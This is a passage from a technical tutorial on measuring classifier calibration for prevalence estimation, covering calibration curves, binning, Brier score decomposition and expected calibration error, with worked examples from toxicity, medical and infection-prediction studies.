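Wu and Resnick had five people label each of about 1,150 comments per platform and took the majority vote. To take part, workers had to practise on five examples with expert answers and then answer four test questions correctly. This screens out careless workers, but people who understand the task can still disagree.

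The number of labellers can change the prevalence. If 30% of readers would find each comment in a set toxic, then with one labeller per comment, 30% of the comments will get a toxic label. With a majority vote of five labellers, about 16% will, and with a very large group almost none will. Scores calibrated against one labeller per comment will therefore look too high when compared with majority votes. Researchers should choose the number of labellers in advance and keep it the same for every sample they want to compare.

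In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) discuss two ways to keep the disagreement in the data. One is to collect many labels per item and use the share of people who choose each answer. This allows a score to be compared with the share for a single item, but it is very expensive. For this method, they used an existing dataset with 100 labels per item, in which people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The cheaper method is to ask two or three people for a probability. Both methods ranked five language models in the same order by calibration.

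People's probabilities can be miscalibrated too. In one of the datasets that Epping and colleagues examined, about 75% of the images with an uncorrected group average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Probability labels therefore need checking against some items with known answers, where they exist.

### Keeping fitting and testing apart

Researchers can use the labels to correct miscalibrated scores, but they need different labels to test the correction. Some methods fit the labels so closely that they always seem to work when tested on the same ones. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that isotonic regression, a common method explained below, produces scores that are perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it. Suppose ten labelled items have similar scores and three are positive, although the true rate for such items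 is 20%. Isotonic regression may change their scores to 0.30, which will look correct in a test on the same ten items because exactly 30% of them are positive.

The simplest remedy is to split the labels at random, fitting the correction on one part and testing it on the other. But this wastes labels, which is a serious drawback when there are few positives. *Cross-fitting* uses them all:

1. Divide the labelled items at random into, say, five parts.
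2. Fit the correction on four parts and apply it to the fifth.
3. Repeat until every part has had its turn, so that each item has a corrected score from a fit that did not use its label.
4. Compare all the corrected scores with the labels.

Near-duplicates have to stay in the same part of the data split. Epping and colleagues rotated some of their images to create more negatives, and kept all versions of an image together. The same applies to several scans of one patient or several comments copied from one source.

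Choosing between models on the test data can also bias the test. Christodoulou, Natu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable diffusion–perfusion radiomics using apparent diffusion coefficient and arterial spin labeling*, predicted from brain scans whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, had lost the function of a gene called ATRX. They had only 106 patients, so they split the patients into two halves and scored each half with a model trained on the other. They tried six types of model with 120 combinations of settings and reported the results for the one with the highest AUC on those same halves. They acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. It would have been cleaner to choose the settings using only the half used for training.

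A hold-out sample should come from the population whose prevalence is wanted, because even a perfect split can't show whether scores will be right in a different population. Van Calster and colleagues point out that when researchers test a model on the population they developed it for, the average score matches the prevalence almost automatically, so calibration-in-the-large is not very informative. It becomes informative when the labels come from a new population.

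### Plotting the calibration curve

A calibration curve has the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. If the three groups had scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95, their observed shares of 2%, 20% and 80% would put all three points below the diagonal.

Most classifiers give nearly every item its own score, so the usual approach is to group similar scores into bins and plot one point per bin (*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, 2026).

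*Equal-width* bins divide the scale evenly, for example into 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. They are easy to read, but when a property is rare, most items fall into the lowest bin and the highest bins may be almost empty.

*Equal-count* bins each contain the same number of items, so their points are about equally reliable, but a bin can combine items with very different scores. With five equal-count bins in the three-group example, the top bin contains all 2,000 items from the middle and high groups, of which 35% are positive. If the classifier gave these groups scores of 0.30 and 0.50 instead of 0.20 and 0.80, the bin's average score would still be 0.35, and its point would be exactly on the diagonal even though every score in the bin was wrong.

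With either kind, each point should sit horizontally at the average score in its bin, not at the bin's midpoint. The low group has a score of 0.02 and a true rate of 2%, but plotting it at 0.05, the midpoint of the lowest equal-width bin, would make the scores look more than double the true rate. If the sample over-represents high scores, the labels also need weighting within each bin. Otherwise, a sample with equal numbers from the middle and high groups would show 50% positives in the combined bin instead of 35%.

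Changing the number of bins can greatly change the calibration curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different curves. One had a sharp spike only because a bin contained too few forecasts.

They recommend isotonic regression, which chooses the bins automatically by assuming that the share of positives never falls as the score rises. The standard method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, works as follows:

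1. Sort the items by score and treat each distinct score as its own bin.
2. Wherever a bin has a higher share of positives than the next one up, merge the two and calculate their combined share.
3. Repeat until the shares no longer fall anywhere.

The result is a series of steps that doesn't depend on a choice of bins. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) also favours this method because an arbitrary choice of bins can determine the conclusion.

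Another option is to fit a smooth curve. Van Calster and colleagues suggest flexible methods such as loess, which estimates the share of positives at each score mainly from items with nearby scores. Wu and Resnick used logistic regression, which needs fewer labels but assumes the curve has a particular S-shape. If the real curve has another shape, a logistic fit will hide it, so plotting the binned points as well is useful.

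### Adding intervals and a histogram

Readers may mistake noise for signal in a calibration curve plotted without intervals. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe two kinds of interval. *Confidence bands* surround the estimated curve and show where the true curve could plausibly be. *Consistency bands* surround the diagonal and show how far the estimated curve could stray by chance if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Confidence bands are more useful for estimating prevalence, while consistency bands are better for deciding whether there is any miscalibration.

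A histogram of the scores in the whole population should accompany the curve, because the effect of an error on the prevalence estimate depends on how many items it affects. With 1,000 proportional labels in the three-group example, the 95% interval is about ±1 percentage point in the low group and ±11 in the high group. The low group is 16 times as large, so it adds more uncertainty to the prevalence estimate (±0.8 points) than the high group does (±0.55), even though its interval is much narrower on the plot. The middle group adds the most, at about ±1 point.

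### Reading the shape of the curve

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of positives in the hold-out sample divided by the sum of the scores for the whole sample. A ratio above 1 means the scores are too low on average and will underestimate the prevalence, while a ratio below 1 means they are too high and will overestimate it.

The *calibration intercept* and *calibration slope* use log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 for a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The intercept, which is negative when scores are too high, is the amount that someone would have to add to the log odds of every score to make the total right. The slope comes from fitting a straight line to the log odds:

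log odds of the true probability = a + slope × log odds of the score.

The slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

The table shows how this works for five sets of scores in the three-group example, where the true rates are 2%, 20% and 80%.

| Scores for the low, middle and high groups | Position of the curve | Observed / expected | Intercept | Slope | Average score |
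|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02, 0.20, 0.80 | On the diagonal | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 8.6% |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | Below it throughout | 0.42 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 20.25% |
| 0.0004, 0.059, 0.941 | Above it, then below | 1.53 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| 0.125, 0.333, 0.667 | Below it, then above | 0.47 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 18.3% |
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.96 | Above it, then below | 1.00 | 0 | 0.7 | 8.6% |

A curve entirely below the diagonal means that the average score is too high. Wu and Resnick found this pattern for the Perspective API on all three platforms, where fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic. The curves differed slightly between platforms, so each platform needed its own. For example, a YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score.

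When the curve crosses the diagonal, the effect on the estimate depends on where most of the items are. When a property is rare, errors at low scores usually decide the result. The third set of scores is too extreme, which is typical of *overfitted* models, which have learned random quirks of their training data. These scores underestimate the low and middle groups by 369 positives and overestimate the high group by only 71, so the estimate falls to 5.6%. The fourth set is too cautious. Its scores are too low in the high group, but the 8,000 items in the low group have scores of 12.5% instead of 2%, so the estimate more than doubles.

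The last set gives the right total because the errors cancel. With a slope of 0.7, they may not cancel in another population or a subgroup with a different mix of scores. The second set has the opposite problem, a good slope with a total that is far too high. All three numbers are therefore worth reporting. The curve is too, since an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee that it is close to the diagonal, as Van Calster and colleagues note.

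One example is a model for diagnosing coronary artery disease in patients with chest pain. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients, of whom 31% had the disease. Other researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model overestimated risk there, with an intercept of −1.04, even though the higher prevalence would suggest underestimation. The slope was 0.63, so the scores were also too extreme. Knowing that prevalence differs between two places is not enough to predict the direction of the error.

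Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which many medical papers still use to assess calibration. It sorts patients into arbitrary groups and gives a single p-value, which doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or by how much. It also often fails to detect miscalibration.

### A calibration curve from 106 patients

The glioblastoma study illustrates both the uses and the limits of a small sample. Of the 106 patients, 19 (17.9%) had ATRX loss. Christodoulou and colleagues used three equal-width bins. In the table, the expected number is the number of patients multiplied by their average score. The 95% intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

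| Range of scores | Patients | Average score | Expected positives | Observed positives | Observed share (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.33 | 88 | 0.058 | 5.1 | 11 | 12.5% (7% to 21%) |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 11 | 0.462 | 5.1 | 6 | 54.5% (28% to 79%) |
| 0.67 to 1 | 7 | 0.802 | 5.6 | 2 | 28.6% (8% to 64%) |
| All | 106 | 0.149 | 15.8 | 19 | 17.9% |

The scores add up to about 16 positives, so averaging them gives a prevalence of 14.9%, three percentage points too low. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1.20, but its 95% interval, using the formula in Sadatsafavi and colleagues, runs from 0.80 to 1.81. We therefore can't tell from this sample whether the average score is too low in general or was too low for these patients by chance.

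The curve drops in the top bin, where the average score is 0.802 but only two of seven patients had ATRX loss. With so few patients, the true share could be anything from 8% to 64%, so the drop doesn't show that patients with the highest scores are at lower risk than those in the middle. Isotonic regression on these three bins would merge the top two, giving a share of 8 out of 18, or 44%. The whole range from 8% to 64% is below the average score, which suggests that the highest scores are too high, and one patient without ATRX loss had a score of 1.000.

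The bottom bin's error looks smaller but affects the prevalence more, because the bin contains 83% of the patients. It has about six more positives than expected, while the top bin has between three and four fewer. These errors partly cancel, so the expected total is closer to the observed total than you would guess from either bin alone. Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the scores as risks without recalibrating them. But 19 positives are too few for a reliable correction, and measuring the observed-to-expected ratio to within about 10% would take around 1,900 patients.

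## Scoring the probabilities with the Brier score

A calibration curve shows where the scores are wrong, but papers often summarise the quality of a classifier's probabilities in a single number instead. The usual choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × sum over all items of (score − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better. A score of 0.80 adds 0.04 to the sum if the item is positive and 0.64 if it is negative. Giving every item 0.50 always results in 0.25.

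Brier's original formula also added the squared error for the opposite outcome ("no rain"), so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. *Calibration in Context* (2026) still uses that form, which suits problems with more than two classes. Brier scores from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers used the same formula.

### Why the true probability gets the best score

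Suppose an item has a true probability q of being positive and the classifier gives it a score of p. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the score. The second is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so the true probability has a lower expected error than any other score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. In the three-group example, an item in the middle group has a 20% chance of being positive. Its expected squared error is 0.16 with a score of 0.20, 0.20 with a score of 0, and 0.25 with a score of 0.50.

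The squaring is essential because, with the mean absolute difference, the best score for the same item would be 0. Its expected error would be 0.20, compared with 0.32 for a score of 0.20. The best scores for the three groups would then be 0, 0 and 1, and their average would be 5.0%, the same underestimate that counting gives.

### Splitting the score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines miscalibration, separation and prevalence. Murphy's proof was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same result by comparing three sets of scores for the same items:

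1. The *issued* scores are the ones the classifier gave.
2. The *recalibrated* scores replace each issued score with the observed share of positives among the items that have it.
3. The *constant* score is the prevalence, for every item.

Writing B for the Brier score of each set, and adding and subtracting the same quantities, gives

B(issued) = [B(issued) − B(recalibrated)] − [B(constant) − B(recalibrated)] + B(constant).

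The first bracket is the *reliability*, the second is the *resolution* and the last term is the *uncertainty*. To see what they measure, take all the items with score s, of which a share o are positive. By the same algebra as before, their mean squared error is o(1 − o) + (s − o)². Recalibrating sets s equal to o and removes the second part, while the constant score replaces s with the prevalence. Averaging over all the items therefore gives

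- reliability = average of (score − observed share)²,
- resolution = average of (observed share − prevalence)²,
- uncertainty = prevalence × (1 − prevalence).

For the distorted scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95, the reliability is 0.80 × 0.08² + 0.15 × 0.30² + 0.05 × 0.15² = 0.0197. The resolution is 0.80 × 0.066² + 0.15 × 0.114² + 0.05 × 0.714² = 0.0309, and the uncertainty is 0.086 × 0.914 = 0.0786. The Brier score is 0.0786 − 0.0309 + 0.0197 = 0.0674.

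| Scores for the low, middle and high groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Error in estimated prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02, 0.20, 0.80 | 0 | 0.0309 | 0.0786 | 0.0477 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.0197 | 0.0309 | 0.0786 | 0.0674 | +11.65 points |
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.96 | 0.0014 | 0.0309 | 0.0786 | 0.0490 | 0 |
| 0.086 for every item | 0 | 0 | 0.0786 | 0.0786 | 0 |

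The distorted classifier has a lower (better) Brier score than the constant, 0.0674 against 0.0786, because its resolution outweighs its miscalibration. But its estimate of the prevalence is 20.25%, which is 11.65 percentage points too high, while the constant's estimate is exactly right. Choosing between them by Brier score would therefore select the one that gets the prevalence wrong.

Confusingly, a high reliability term means the scores are badly calibrated. Some newer papers call the reliability term miscalibration and the resolution term discrimination. Resolution is not quite the same as the discrimination that AUC measures, because it ignores whether the higher scores go to the positives or the negatives. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* gives the example of a classifier that scores every positive 0 and every negative 1, which has the highest possible resolution but an AUC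 of 0.

Separating the terms can show why a Brier score has changed. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of blood cells showed cancer. One group practised with an AI that displayed cautious probabilities. In a later test without the AI, this group's reliability term had fallen from 0.063 to about 0.04, a larger improvement than in the groups that saw confident probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers. Its resolution rose by only 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups. Practising with the cautious AI had mainly made people less certain, and had done little to help them recognise cancer cells.

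Calculating the terms is harder when nearly every item has its own score. The recalibrated scores are then all 0 or 1, so B(recalibrated) is zero and the whole Brier score is counted as miscalibration, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Sorting the scores into bins avoids this, but Siegert explains that the three terms then usually don't add up to the Brier score, because they use each bin's average score instead of the individual scores.

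In the previous section's example, where one bin hid the errors in the middle and high groups' scores (0.30 and 0.50), the reliability appears to be 0 but is really 0.006. The three terms add up to 0.0612, but the Brier score is 0.0537. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this mismatch by recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression and then taking differences between Brier scores. Their terms always add up to the Brier score and are never negative. With few labels, though, isotonic regression also fits noise, which makes the scores look worse calibrated than they are.

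### How the reliability term limits the prevalence error

The reliability term puts a ceiling on how wrong the estimated prevalence can be. For each score, let the gap be the score minus the observed share of positives. Averaged over all items, the gap is the average score minus the prevalence, and the reliability is the average of the squared gap. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

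reliability = (average score − prevalence)² + variance of the gaps.

A variance can't be negative, so the squared prevalence error is at most the reliability. The equation rearranges one that Yates (1982) used in *External Correspondence* to connect different ways of splitting the Brier score.

For the distorted scores, the error in the prevalence estimate can be at most √0.0197, or 14.1 percentage points, and it is actually 11.65. It would reach the maximum only if every score were wrong by the same amount in the same direction. With scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96, the maximum is 3.7 points, but the scores' errors cancel and the estimate is exactly right. A small reliability term therefore guarantees a small error in the estimate, but the error can also be small when the term is large.

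The ceiling also holds for binned scores if the calculation uses each bin's average score. It applies to the labelled sample, so the error for the whole population can exceed the ceiling by chance.

The ceiling is most useful when a paper reports the reliability term but not the average score. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether new words would be present in later periods of a text collection. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.067 and a reliability of 0.00009, so their average can't have been wrong by more than about one percentage point. The distorted classifier's average is wrong by 11.65 points, although its Brier score is almost the same.

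For rare properties, the ceiling is usually too high to be useful. The reliability would have to be 0.00000001 or less to guarantee an estimate within 10% of a prevalence of 0.1%. Comparing the average score directly with the observed share is much more informative for these properties.

### Comparing with a base-rate forecast

A Brier score means little without a benchmark. The usual one is the constant forecast of the prevalence, which gives the *skill score*:

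skill score = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty.

The skill score is 39% for the calibrated scores in the three-group example, 14% for the distorted ones and 0 for the constant. It is positive only if the resolution is larger than the reliability, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats as the minimum for a useful forecast. A classifier can meet this minimum and still estimate prevalence badly, as the distorted one does. Meeting it is also unnecessary for estimating prevalence, since the constant has no skill but its average is right.

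The prevalence can also be too easy a benchmark. Siegert argues that if an event's rate follows a trend or a seasonal pattern, the benchmark should too. For example, a model for influenza should have to beat a forecast that uses the usual rate for each month.

Brier scores are small when positives are rare because the uncertainty is small. The uncertainty is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.0099 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. In *ITU-DESC* (2026), a model predicted dementia among 50,041 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, of whom 1,138 developed it. Its Brier score was 0.021, but always predicting the average risk would have scored 0.022, so the skill score was only 6.8%. Even so, the average predicted risk was within 0.003 percentage points of the observed rate, which made the estimated total number of cases almost exactly right.

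At very low prevalence, the Brier score barely changes even when the prevalence estimate is completely wrong. If 0.1% of items are positive, assigning every item a probability of 0.001 gives a Brier score of 0.000999. Assigning every item 0, which implies that there are no positives, gives 0.001000, and so does assigning every item 0.002, which doubles the true prevalence.

### Why scores from different populations are not comparable

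Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one with a Brier score of 0.13 and the other with 0.23. Lower scores are better, but the first diagnostician did worse than someone who always forecast the disease rate among the same patients would have done, while the second did better. The rate was 10% among the first one's patients, and always forecasting 10% would have scored 0.09. It was 45% among the second one's patients, and always forecasting 45% would have scored 0.2475.

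Dividing by the uncertainty does not fully solve the problem, because two populations with the same prevalence can differ in how predictable they are. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) compares three populations with a prevalence of 50%. Everyone has a 50% risk in the first, risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in the second, and everyone's risk is either 0 or 100% in the third. Predicting everyone's true risk would give Brier scores of 0.25, about 0.17 and 0, and therefore skill scores of 0, 33% and 100%. For the same reason, comparing a classifier's Brier scores across regions, languages or age groups requires caution.

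These populations also show that a perfect model does not generally have a Brier score of 0. Hoessly suggests that readers should suspect an error if the score is exactly 0. It is also a mistake to dismiss a model because it barely beats the constant prediction, since even perfect predictions will barely beat it if most people's true risks are close to the average.

A low Brier score does not guarantee good calibration, and assuming it does is the misreading that matters most for prevalence. Hoessly describes two patients with true risks of 30% and 70% whose predictions match their risks, and two others with true risks of 20% and 80% whose predictions are 44% and 100%. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for both pairs. (Hoessly gives 0.20 for the second, but it works out to 0.21.) The average prediction equals the average true risk in the first pair but is 22 percentage points too high in the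 second.

Squaring also removes the sign of an error, so the Brier score penalizes errors that cancel out as much as errors that add up. Adding 0.02 to every calibrated score in the three-group example raises the Brier score from 0.0477 to 0.0481 and the estimated prevalence from 8.6% to 10.6%. Adding 0.02 to half the scores in each group and subtracting it from the other half raises the Brier score by the same amount but leaves the estimated prevalence at 8.6%.

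A rise of 0.0004 would also be too small to detect in practice, because with 1,000 randomly sampled labels the Brier score in this example has a standard error of about 0.005. The average gap between score and label would be much easier to detect, at 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7 points.

### Does the score measure clinical usefulness?

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) criticised researchers for using the score to recommend tests and models to doctors. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients and is deadly if missed but easy to treat. One test finds 95% of cases and clears 50% of healthy people, and another finds 50% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people. Doctors should prefer the first test, but it has the worse Brier score (0.41 against 0.14) if each result counts as a probability of 0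 or 1.

Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit* instead, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus a penalty for false positives. The penalty depends on the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If that risk is 5%, a false positive counts one nineteenth as much as a true positive, and the net benefit is 0.169 for the first test and 0.098 for the second. Assel and colleagues don't object to the Brier score in general, and they use it when developing models.

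Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reply that the two measures are closely related. The Brier score is the average loss from wrong decisions over all treatment thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. The objection is therefore to including thresholds that no doctor would use, and they propose averaging over a plausible range instead. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also adapts the score to account for clinical consequences.

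Recommended thresholds for preventive treatment of breast cancer range from 1.66% to 3%. In one test, a model tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the other three models. The same model had the best score when only the recommended range of thresholds was counted, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

This answers the objection for treatment decisions, but the restricted score is a poor guide to prevalence because it treats every score above the range as if it were at the top of it. In the three-group example, with the range restricted to 1.66% to 3%, the result would be the same for scores of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.80 as for scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05, even though the first set averages 8.6% and the second 2.6%.

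### Eighteen models for respiratory infections

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, tried to predict which pathogens patients in Sichuan, China, would test positive for. They had complete test results for 21,395 patients but only basic information such as age, occupation and date, and no symptoms. They could fit models for 18 pathogens, with an average AUC of 0.77, so the models ranked patients fairly well.

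The mean Brier score was 0.0838. Hu and colleagues give 0.0847 for a forecast that uses only each pathogen's prevalence, and conclude that the probabilities added almost nothing beyond prevalence. The mean calibration slope was 0.41, which means the probabilities were much too extreme.

The results are worse than that comparison suggests, because 0.0847 does not match the positive rates in the same paper. With those rates, prevalence × (1 − prevalence) averages 0.038 over the 18 pathogens. Every model did worse than the constant forecast for its own pathogen. For influenza, which 9.9% of patients had, the model's Brier score was 0.123, while the constant forecast would have scored 0.090.

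The likely cause is that the researchers gave positives extra weight in training, so that positives and negatives counted equally overall. They did this to keep the models from missing rare pathogens, but it pushes the scores up. The same weighting would turn the calibrated scores in the three-group example into about 0.18, 0.73 and 0.98. The AUC would still be 0.864, but the Brier score would be 0.111, worse than the constant, and the average score would be 30% instead of 8.6%. The slope in this example would stay at 1, so the weighting doesn't explain the models' low slope, and they were probably overfitted as well.

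For influenza, the fitted intercept and slope imply that patients with a score of 0.5 had about a 14% chance of testing positive, and those with a score of 0.9 about a 46% chance. Averaging such scores would greatly overestimate how common influenza was. Hu and colleagues advise against treating the scores as risks unless they are recalibrated, but suggest that they could help decide whom to test first.

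### What to report beside the score

For a prevalence estimate, the most important figures to report with the Brier score are the average predicted probability and the observed share of positives in the same hold-out sample, with an interval for the difference. All of these need weighting if the sample over-represents high predicted probabilities. The next most important figure is the Brier score from predicting the observed prevalence for every case, which shows how much of the model's Brier score is due to prevalence alone.

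The reliability and resolution terms are worth reporting along with the method used to calculate them, since the choice of bins can change both. Hoessly also recommends a calibration curve, a measure of discrimination, and a bootstrap interval for the Brier score. The bootstrap interval comes from recalculating the score on many random resamples of the labelled items.

For the distorted classifier, a short report could read: "Brier score 0.067 (constant forecast 0.079), reliability 0.020, resolution 0.031, AUC 0.86, average score 20.3%, observed prevalence 8.6%." A reader would see from the last two numbers that the average score should not be used without correction, and the resolution and AUC would suggest that the classifier is worth recalibrating.

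## Measuring miscalibration with expected calibration error

The reliability term of the Brier score is hard to interpret because it averages squared gaps. A value of 0.0197 does not look like a classifier that more than doubles the prevalence. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages the absolute gaps instead, so its units are the same as those of prevalence. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, define it for the positive class as

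ECE = average over items of |score − share of positives among all items with that score|.

This definition refers to a whole population. The usual estimate from a labelled sample uses the bins of a calibration curve:

estimated ECE = sum over bins of (bin's share of the items) × |average score − observed share of positives|.

For the distorted scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95, with one bin per group, the ECE is 0.80 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.1165. The scores are wrong by 11.65 percentage points on average. The estimated prevalence is wrong by the same amount, because every score is too high.

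### A ceiling on the prevalence error

The error in the estimated prevalence is the average of the signed gaps, while ECE is the average of their absolute values. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in the first average but not in the second, so the prevalence error is never larger in magnitude than the ECE. This bound is at least as tight as the square root of the Brier score's reliability term.

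| Scores for the low, middle and high groups | ECE | Square root of reliability | Error in estimated prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02, 0.20, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.1165 | 0.140 | +11.65 points |
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.96 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0 |

With scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96, the low group's scores add up to 80 fewer positives than the group contains, and the high group's add up to 80 more. ECE adds the sizes of the two errors, giving 160 / 10,000 = 0.016, but in the prevalence estimate they cancel.

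ECE is the total overestimate plus the total underestimate, and the prevalence error is the overestimate minus the underestimate, so both parts can be worked out from these two figures. In the glioblastoma study, the ECE was 0.098, but the average score was only 3.0 points too low because the errors in the three bins partly cancelled.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits ECE another way, into over-confidence and under-confidence. These terms describe whether scores are too extreme, not whether they are too high. For example, scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96 show only over-confidence, because 0.01 is too close to 0 and 0.96 is too close to 1. But the first error lowers the estimated prevalence and the second raises it.

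These two errors would no longer cancel if the three groups made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the items instead of 80%, 15% and 5%, with the same true rates. The prevalence would be 23%, but the scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96 would average 25.7%, an error of 2.7 points. The ECE would rise from 0.016 to 0.037, and the original ECE would not be an upper bound on the new error.

The *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, is an upper limit that holds for every mix of these groups. Here it is 0.16. However, this limit is very loose, and in practice it often comes from the bin with the fewest labels.

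### A low ECE without discrimination

A model that always predicts the base rate has an ECE of 0 (*Understanding Model Calibration*, 2025), like the unskilled forecaster who always says 30%. In *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, Fujisawa and Futami (2025) found that as they increased regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, a trained model's predictions collapsed to the overall rate of positives and its ECE approached zero.

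Card and Smith avoided this problem by using calibration error only to choose between models. They trained each model in the ordinary way, which also rewards discrimination, and then picked the regularisation strength that gave the lowest calibration error on held-out texts. To make the choice less dependent on the bins, they averaged the calibration errors computed with three to seven equal-count bins.

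### Top-label ECE measures something else

Deep-learning papers usually use the name ECE for a different quantity. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives the classical definition, which compares *confidence* with *accuracy* in bins, typically 15 of equal width. Confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any class, and accuracy is how often the class with that probability is correct. According to *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), the paper that introduced ECE did not state explicitly which probability to use, and a later paper by Guo and colleagues used the highest one.

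This top-label ECE can be zero even when the estimated prevalence is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives half the items a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and the true rates are 30% and 90%. Its confidence in the predicted label is 0.8 for every item, and its predictions are correct for 70% of the first half and 90% of the second. Overall accuracy is therefore 80%, which matches the confidence, so the top-label ECE is zero. But the mean score gives an estimated prevalence of 50%, while the true prevalence is 60%.

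| Score | True rate | Predicted class | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 30% | Negative | 0.8 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 90% | Positive | 0.8 | 90% |
| Average: 0.5 | 60% | | 0.8 | 80% |

Suppose a classifier gives half the items a score of 0.8 and the other half a score of 0.2, and that 90% of the first half and 30% of the second are positive. Its confidence in the predicted label is always 0.8 and its predictions are right 80% of the time, so the top-label ECE is 0. But the average score puts the prevalence at 50% when it is 60%. The positive-class ECE is 0.10, which matches the error in the prevalence estimate. Using smaller bins for the top-label ECE would not reveal this error, because both halves have exactly the same confidence.

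The problem arises because top-label ECE pools scores of 0.2 with 0.8, 0.1 with 0.9, and so on. The two versions of ECE can differ a great deal when both classes are common, but they are nearly equal when a property is rare and almost no scores exceed 0.5, because there is little to pool.

Readers can usually tell which version a paper used from its formula or its calibration curve. The paper used the top-label version if the formula contains accuracy or if a curve for two classes starts at 0.5. The Brier score needs the same check, since *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates it from confidence and whether the prediction was correct.

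Even the term "positive-class ECE" can be ambiguous. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that three clinical models had a much larger calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class. The two errors would be equal if calculated on the same patients, because the probabilities of having and not having a condition add up to 1. The comparison only makes sense if each error comes from a different set of patients, which is not what positive-class ECE means here.

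### What binning hides and what noise adds

The binned estimate can be too low because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. In the earlier example with scores of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.50 in five equal-count bins, this cancellation makes the estimated ECE 0, although the true value is 0.030.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) construct a more extreme case in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. The scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the true rate switches 25 times between 0.2 above the score and 0.2 below it. Every score is wrong by 0.2, so the average squared gap is 0.04. With ten bins, the binned version of that average is at most 0.016, however many labels there are. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that an error of zero with one set of bins does not guarantee a small error with another.

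This fault matters less when estimating prevalence in a fixed population, because errors that cancel within a bin also cancel in the overall average. They start to affect the estimate when the mix of items within the bin changes.

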